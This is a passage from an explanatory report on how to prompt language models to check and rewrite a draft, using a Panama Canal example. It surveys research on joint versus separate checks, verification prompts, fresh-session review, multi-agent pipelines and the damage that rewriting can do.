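Combining the checks in one request is riskier when a text is good in one respect and bad in another. If the Panama draft is fluent and well organized, for example, a halo effect would make the model more lenient about the date and the causal claim. This kind of error is less likely when a draft is weak throughout.

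Listing the criteria together can also make them clearer. The claim that the canal caused San Francisco's growth could count as a factual error or as a faulty inference. A model given both criteria can assign the problem to one of them. In separate calls, it might report the claim twice, or omit it both times because the problem seems to belong to the other check.

The amount of reasoning may also matter. Asking for ten criteria in one call could shorten the reasoning for each, as putting ten problems in one prompt did in Li and colleagues' tests. In PRIMEAPE, the rationales were half as long when criteria were judged jointly as when they were judged separately, but the joint verdicts agreed better with people. Shorter reasoning seems to harm performance on problems that need many steps, and simply choosing between two answers may not need many.

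Stronger models generally handled joint calls better. GPT-5 improved with joint calls where GPT-4o got worse, and GPT-OSS-20B's results changed less than Qwen2.5-3B's. But larger models in the same family were not always more stable. On the scientific answers, Qwen3-32B changed its verdicts more often than Qwen3-8B.

The number of criteria also differs. *Multi-Crit* has three or four per prompt on average, PRIMEAPE has five, and the medical checklists have up to ten, the limit the researchers set. A request to check a short draft for facts, style and logic has three, which is at the low end of this range.

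### Finding an error that nobody has pointed out

Editing differs from judging with a checklist because an editor has to find the wrong date among many correct statements without being told what to look for.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, as reviewers of scientific manuscripts. Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Some changed a number in the abstract so that it contradicted the results. Others reversed a conclusion or misdescribed a figure. Nearly all the errors contradicted evidence elsewhere in the text, and the rest contradicted a figure.

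With an ordinary request for a review, the models found 12.1% of the errors. When the prompt also told them to verify the manuscript's claims, they found 22.2%. The instruction named particular checks, such as comparing numbers in the abstract with those in the tables.

| Model and input | Ordinary prompt | Verification prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, text only | 11% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, text and figures | 6% | 16% |
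| Pixtral-Large, text only | 18% | 25% |
| Pixtral-Large, text and figures | 14% | 25% |

Both prompts required a full review with a score, strengths and weaknesses, so the experiment shows that emphasis and specific instructions help, but not that finding errors in a separate call would work better than in a joint one. Alharbi used the verification prompt only on manuscripts with inserted errors and measured how many of those errors the models found, so the results don't show whether the prompt also produced more false alarms.

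Detection varied widely with the type of error. With the ordinary prompt and only the text, Pixtral-Large found 36% of the contradictory numbers and Qwen found 1%. Neither model found any of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. A wrong date in the Panama draft may be easier to catch, because a model can compare it with what it learned in training instead of searching a long manuscript for a contradiction.

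Half of the text-only reviews described figures that the models had not received, even though the form included an instruction to write "not assessable" when figures were missing.

In 2023, Liu and Shah similarly found that a specific question, such as a request to identify errors, worked better than a request to write a review. Their study also compared two goals, rather than one combined request with several separate ones.

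### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to have had a model correct the same drafts for facts, style and logic together and then for each one alone. CLFEC tests correcting language and factual errors together, which is close to ordinary editing, but it doesn't cover all three checks. *Multi-Crit* has the closest criteria, since models judged factuality, logic and conciseness both together and separately. But the models chose between two answers about an image, so they didn't have to find or fix an error.

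A direct test would put one factual error, one faulty inference and one style error into each draft. A model would then check for each kind of error separately and for all three together. The researchers would count the errors it fixed and the correct passages it damaged. They would also include a control prompt of the same length with no extra task.

Such a test would need many drafts. If a model finds 90% of the false dates when that is its only task and 85% in a combined check, researchers would need about 680 drafts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. They could need fewer if they used the same drafts in both conditions. A user who tries both methods on a few texts is unlikely to learn which one works better.

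## Dividing the work into separate passes

No study has directly tested separate passes for editing a draft, so the evidence comes from other tasks. The table orders the remedies by how much they separate the work.

| Remedy | What it separates | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the instructions | Sorting out the rules from writing the answer | One request per set of rules |
| Thinking mode | Reasoning from the visible answer | Reasoning tokens |
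| Passes in one conversation | One job from the next, with all earlier text still in view | One request per pass, each longer than the last |
| Passes in fresh sessions | The jobs and also the text the model sees | One request per pass, plus carrying over what the next one needs |

### Rewriting the instructions

Anand and Chattaraj automated the first remedy with their instruction compiler, a single request in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrites a list of instructions. It has to:

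1. group the instructions by type, with reasoning first and format last;
2. merge those that overlap;
3. say which one takes priority when two conflict;
4. lay out the result as a numbered checklist;
5. end with a reminder to verify every item.

The compiler may not add or drop a rule. A company can reuse the rewritten list for all later requests, so the cost per answer is small.

The first column of figures in the next table gives the average change in the per-constraint rate over prompts with 8 to 20 instructions, in percentage points with a 95% confidence interval. The other columns give the rate with 20 instructions, including two controls. One control padded the original list with extra text, and the other used a program to sort the list by type without rewording it.

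| Model | Average change | Original | Compiled | Padded | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +11.0 (7.9 to 14.5) | 20.4% | 32.2% | 21.2% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.3 (1.2 to 5.5) | 45.3% | 50.3% | 48.2% | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.2 (−4.7 to 2.2) | 62.7% | 56.0% | 48.6% | 50.1% |

For GPT-5-mini, the controls made almost no difference, so the gain came from the rewriting. The evidence for rewriting is weaker for Gemini, where padding alone produced 2.9 of the 5.0 points gained with 20 instructions. Sonnet did best with the original list. Anand and Chattaraj did not test the closing reminder separately or compare the compiler with a prompt carefully written by a person.

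They also tried nine models of different sizes with 20 instructions. Weaker models generally gained more, while GPT-5.5 gained 4 points and the largest Claude and Gemini models lost 1 or 2. Even with the compiler, GPT-5-mini broke two thirds of the 20 instructions.

Adding advice to a prompt can also make the output worse. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 30 cases per task. After Commey added generic rules to the user's prompt, the number of Qwen answers that met the citation and content requirements fell from 26 to 9. Describing the required output more exactly helped both models extract data. Because the study used few cases and small models, its results are mainly a reason to test a prompt after changing it.

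### What the laboratories advise

Laboratories now recommend shorter prompts for their newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises users to describe the result they want and let the model choose how to reach it. It warns that instructions left over from older prompts can add noise and make answers mechanical. The AI Algorithm, a newsletter, describes the next guide in *OpenAI Says You're Probably Prompting GPT-5.6 The Wrong Way*. It reports that older models often ignored one of two conflicting rules, while GPT-5.6 uses extra reasoning tokens trying to reconcile them. OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models, which neither guide covers.

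Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company cut more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Most of the prompt had evidently become unnecessary for coding, but the result doesn't show that the deleted instructions had done any harm.

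According to Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5*, the model follows instructions that are too specific even when it should change course, and when instructions are too vague, it falls back on standard practice that may not suit the task.

This advice is mostly about instructions for how to work. It is no reason to drop the 150-word limit from the Panama prompt, since the limit is part of the wanted result, but a long list of steps for reaching 150 words may be unnecessary.

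### Thinking before the visible answer

In the formatting tests by Lee and colleagues, thinking mode recovered much of the accuracy that models lost when they had to use a fixed format. The effect of thinking mode on compliance depends on the rule.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran five Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on the 541 IFEval prompts, with thinking on and off. Thinking lowered joint compliance by a net of only 0.6 to 3.5 points, but the result changed on between 10% and 20% of the prompts, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass.

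Senthil Kumar sorted the 25 types of rule into three groups. "Planning" rules require the model to count something or coordinate parts across the whole answer. "Precision" rules require an exact local form, so one stray word or comma breaks them. Turning thinking on had no stable effect on the rest. The table gives the percentage-point change in compliance when thinking is on.

| Models | Planning (5 types) | Precision (9 types) | Neutral (11 types) |
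|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, all answers | +5.3 | −8.5 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3, answers within 20% of the same length | +3.6 | −1.8 | +0.5 |
| Hunyuan, four models | +10.6 to +20.1 | −5.3 to −9.6 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

Senthil Kumar formed the groups after seeing which rules improved and which got worse, so the Qwen3 results partly reflect how the groups were chosen. The Hunyuan results are better evidence because the groups were already fixed. Earlier studies may have disagreed about whether reasoning helps compliance because their prompts contained different mixtures of rules.

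Most of the loss on precision rules disappears among answers of similar length. Thinking sometimes led to longer answers, which leave more room for mistakes. However, this comparison covers only 43% of the cases and excludes those where thinking changed the length most.

A model can also discuss a rule in its reasoning and then break it. On planning rules, the relevance of the reasoning to the rule had almost no correlation with success (0.02).

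On this evidence, thinking should help with the 150-word total in the Panama prompt but might slightly raise the risk of a forbidden word. This is an extrapolation from open models much weaker than current commercial ones.

### A second pass in the same conversation

A user can ask for corrections in one message and for the friendly 150-word version in the next. Each request then contains fewer instructions, but the earlier text, including any mistakes, stays in the model's context. The model must also process the whole conversation again with every message, so later passes require more computation.

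Whether a second pass helps depends on what it does. Solving a problem first and then converting the solution into the required format usually worked better than doing both at once. Asking strong models to revise their own answers for compliance helped some models but not others. *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) found that, with the small model Qwen2.5-7B, drafting and then revising worked better on maths problems than a pipeline with five specialised roles, and used 7.4 times fewer tokens. On programming problems, however, the revision lowered accuracy by 29.8%, because the request to rewrite led the model to break working code.

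### Checking facts without seeing the draft

Suppose a draft wrongly says that a canal opened in 1904. A language model predicts each token from all the text before it, so if a user asks for the opening year directly below the draft, the model is more likely to answer "1904". If the user asks in a fresh session without the draft, the model can't copy the mistake, though it can still give a wrong year if it learned one in training.

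Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, built a method on this idea. The model writes a draft, turns its claims into check questions, answers them and then writes a corrected version. They compared several ways of answering the questions:

- **Joint:** the model writes the questions and answers in one response, with the draft in view.
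- **Two-step:** it answers all the questions in a second request that omits the draft.
- **Factored:** it answers each question in its own request, without the draft or the other answers.
- **Factored with comparison:** a further request for each question compares the answer with the draft.

They tested these on Llama 65B. For the two kinds of list, the table shows the share of entries that were correct.

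| Method | People born in a city | Members of a category | Supported claims in biographies | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | – | – |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Factored with comparison | – | – | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Hiding the draft helped in every test, but the explicit comparison improved biographies more, adding 7.7 points while hiding the draft added 2.9.

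The corrected biographies had fewer claims, mostly because the model removed false ones. Multiplying the last two columns gives about nine supported claims before and after correction, while unsupported claims fell from about seven to between three and four. The lists lost more correct answers. With the two-step method, correct people per list fell from 0.59 to 0.38.

The wording of the check questions also mattered. On the category lists, factored checking reached 22% with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. In some examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact the question stated. "When did the Panama Canal open?" is therefore a safer check than "Did the Panama Canal open in 1904?"

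These results come from a 2023 model that was not trained to follow instructions, and current models may copy their errors less often. Later researchers have also tried training models to check their own answers. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes training in which a model answers a question, writes and answers a check question, answers the original question again and judges whether the answers agree. This takes one response instead of several requests, but the model can still see its first answer while it checks.

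### Reviewing in a fresh session

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether a model finds more errors in a text when it can't see the conversation that produced it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), and five errors were planted in each. The same model reviewed them in four ways: once in the original session, a second time in that session, in a fresh session with the text and the original request, and in a fresh session with only the text.

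In the next table, precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines the two.

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Original session, first review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, text and request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
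| Original session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Across all the runs, the fresh review had a statistically significant lead only over a second review in the original session (p = 0.004). It did not clearly beat a single review in the original session (p = 0.26) or a fresh review that included the request (p = 0.057). The first version of the paper reported that the fresh review led all three. Song then found that two of those leads came from the first of three runs, and excluded one run of single reviews because its records could not be verified.

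The review language may have affected even the remaining difference. The model reviewed in Korean in the original session and in English in the fresh one, and the matching program compared its findings with Korean descriptions of the planted errors. The program also counted a finding as false if it matched no planted error, although the model's texts may have contained other real mistakes.

The share of errors found varied much more by type than by method.

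| Type of planted error | Fresh, text only | Original, first review | Fresh, text and request | Original, second review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | 48% | 50% | 41% | 40% |
| Contradiction | 37% | 35% | 31% | 31% |
| Unsuitable for its setting | 13% | 18% | 9% | 16% |
| Likely to mislead the reader | 19% | 18% | 14% | 12% |
| Important omission | 19% | 20% | 13% | 14% |

The first two columns differ by at most five points, and Song did not test the differences for significance. Every method missed at least half of the false facts.

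Song also cites work by Tsui in which 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when the text appeared to come from someone else. The user wrote the Panama draft, so a fresh session may matter less for first checking that draft than for checking the model's rewrite.

### One call or several specialised ones

Dividing work also loses information. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express this with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single call can see, and M the message that one call passes to the next. Because the first call produces M from C,

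I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is the amount of information that one thing gives about another. If the fact-checking pass reports only "opening year corrected", the rewriting pass can't learn the new year from the message. It avoids this loss if it also receives the corrected draft.

The inequality guarantees an advantage for the single call only if the model makes perfect use of everything in its context. Real models overlook passages and copy mistakes, so Tran and Kiela expect divided work to match or occasionally outperform a single call when a text is long or full of distractions.

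Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require several linked facts, giving the single call and the divided systems the same total reasoning budget. With 500 reasoning tokens, a single call answered 39.0% of the questions correctly on average. Two models debating each other scored 38.0%, a sequence of steps 37.6%, specialised roles 36.5% and parallel subtasks 34.2%. The ranking varied by model. On one of the two test sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60% with a single call and 66% with either a sequence or a debate. However, a single Gemini call tended to write much less visible reasoning than its budget allowed, so the budgets may not have been equal in practice.

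Zettl and Gosmar (2026), in *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend*, made a similar comparison on 135 programming tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, but did not equalise the cost. Using a planner, a coder and a reviewer in sequence cost 3.2 times as much as a single call and took 3.2 times as long. The single call solved every easy task, so only the harder ones left room for improvement. On those, the single call succeeded in 90.2% of runs and the three roles in 89.4%. Over all tasks, given the uncertainty, the three roles could have raised the success rate by at most 2.5 points.

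Giving the planning and reviewing to the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 lowered the success rate on the harder tasks to 77.3% and still cost 27% more than one call to Opus. The reviewer wrote the final code in this design, so a weak review may have made good code worse, although poor plans could also explain the drop.

Ray (2026) reports in *Agent Capsules* that merging several agents' calls can lower quality without any visible error, because the merged call loses access to tools and its instructions become compressed. Ray's software therefore merges calls only where measured quality stays above a set minimum.

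### What a later rewrite can change

Every pass that rewrites the text can introduce new errors. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this with pairs of opposite edits, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files and then merging them again. A perfect model would restore the original, so any difference is damage. Each edit took place in a fresh session. The table shows how closely the result matched the original for the best three of 19 models.

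| Model | After 2 edits | After 4 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 93.5% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 90.1% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 89.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |

These edits reorganised whole documents of several thousand tokens, while the model's context also contained unneeded documents on the same topic. Correcting one date should therefore do less damage. Most models preserved Python code perfectly but did worse with ordinary prose.

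In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared students' own revisions of 86 essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, with revisions by GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They represented each essay as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The models moved the essays further than the students did, and mostly in the same direction. This happened even when the models were told to correct only the grammar or make minimal edits.

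In one grammar edit, the student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed "perhaps". A reader who checked only the grammar would miss both changes.

The averages are harder to interpret than this example. The models also received comments on each essay from an expert, who could ask for changes to the argument, so some larger changes may have been attempts to follow those comments. A change of style can also move a text in such a space without making any claim false.

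*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports a more reassuring result for short scientific claims. When models were asked to polish the claims and preserve their meaning, human annotators found changes of meaning uncommon, but disagreed about which claims had changed. Asking a model to preserve meaning is therefore sensible, but someone still has to compare the rewrite with the original.

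### The Panama Canal draft in four passes

A user could divide the Panama request into separate passes, in the order below. Parts of this sequence are based on experiments, but nobody has tested all of it.

| Pass | What to ask for | Supported by evidence | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Facts | Open questions about the draft's claims, then answers in a new session without the draft | Hiding the draft reduced errors in Llama 65B | It also helps a current model check a user's text |
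| 2. Logic | A list of conclusions that the corrected facts don't support | Specific requests found more errors than general ones | A separate pass after the facts works best |
| 3. Rewrite | The friendly 150-word version, with thinking on and a list of facts to keep | Solving before formatting helped, as did thinking on rules about the whole text | The list protects the facts |
| 4. Facts again | A list of claims that differ between the corrected draft and the final text, in a new session | Rewriting can change meaning | The model will notice the changes |

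The fact check comes before the logic check because the causal claim depends on the date. If the canal had opened in 1904, San Francisco's growth from 1904 to 1914 would have come after the opening. But the canal opened in 1914, so ships using it can't have caused that growth.

Both checks come before the rewrite because cutting the draft to 150 words could remove the evidence needed to judge its claims. In the first, second and fourth passes, the model should return a list of problems instead of a new draft. This limits the damage from the model's mistakes and lets the user reject false alarms.

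The rewrite may undo a correction. To save words, the model could shorten "San Francisco, which had been growing for decades, also gained trade from the canal" to "San Francisco grew thanks to the canal". The final check is meant to catch such changes. If there is one, the user should correct that sentence instead of requesting another full rewrite, then use a word processor to count the words and search for "canal" and "however".

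The four passes take five requests, because the first pass needs two. They would use roughly 5,000 tokens instead of about 1,000, not counting reasoning. At the Opus 5.5 prices that Zettl and Gosmar list, they would cost about three cents instead of one. The extra time probably matters more than the extra money, since the user has to read each list, decide which corrections to accept and repeat any necessary background, such as who the newsletter is for, in each new session.
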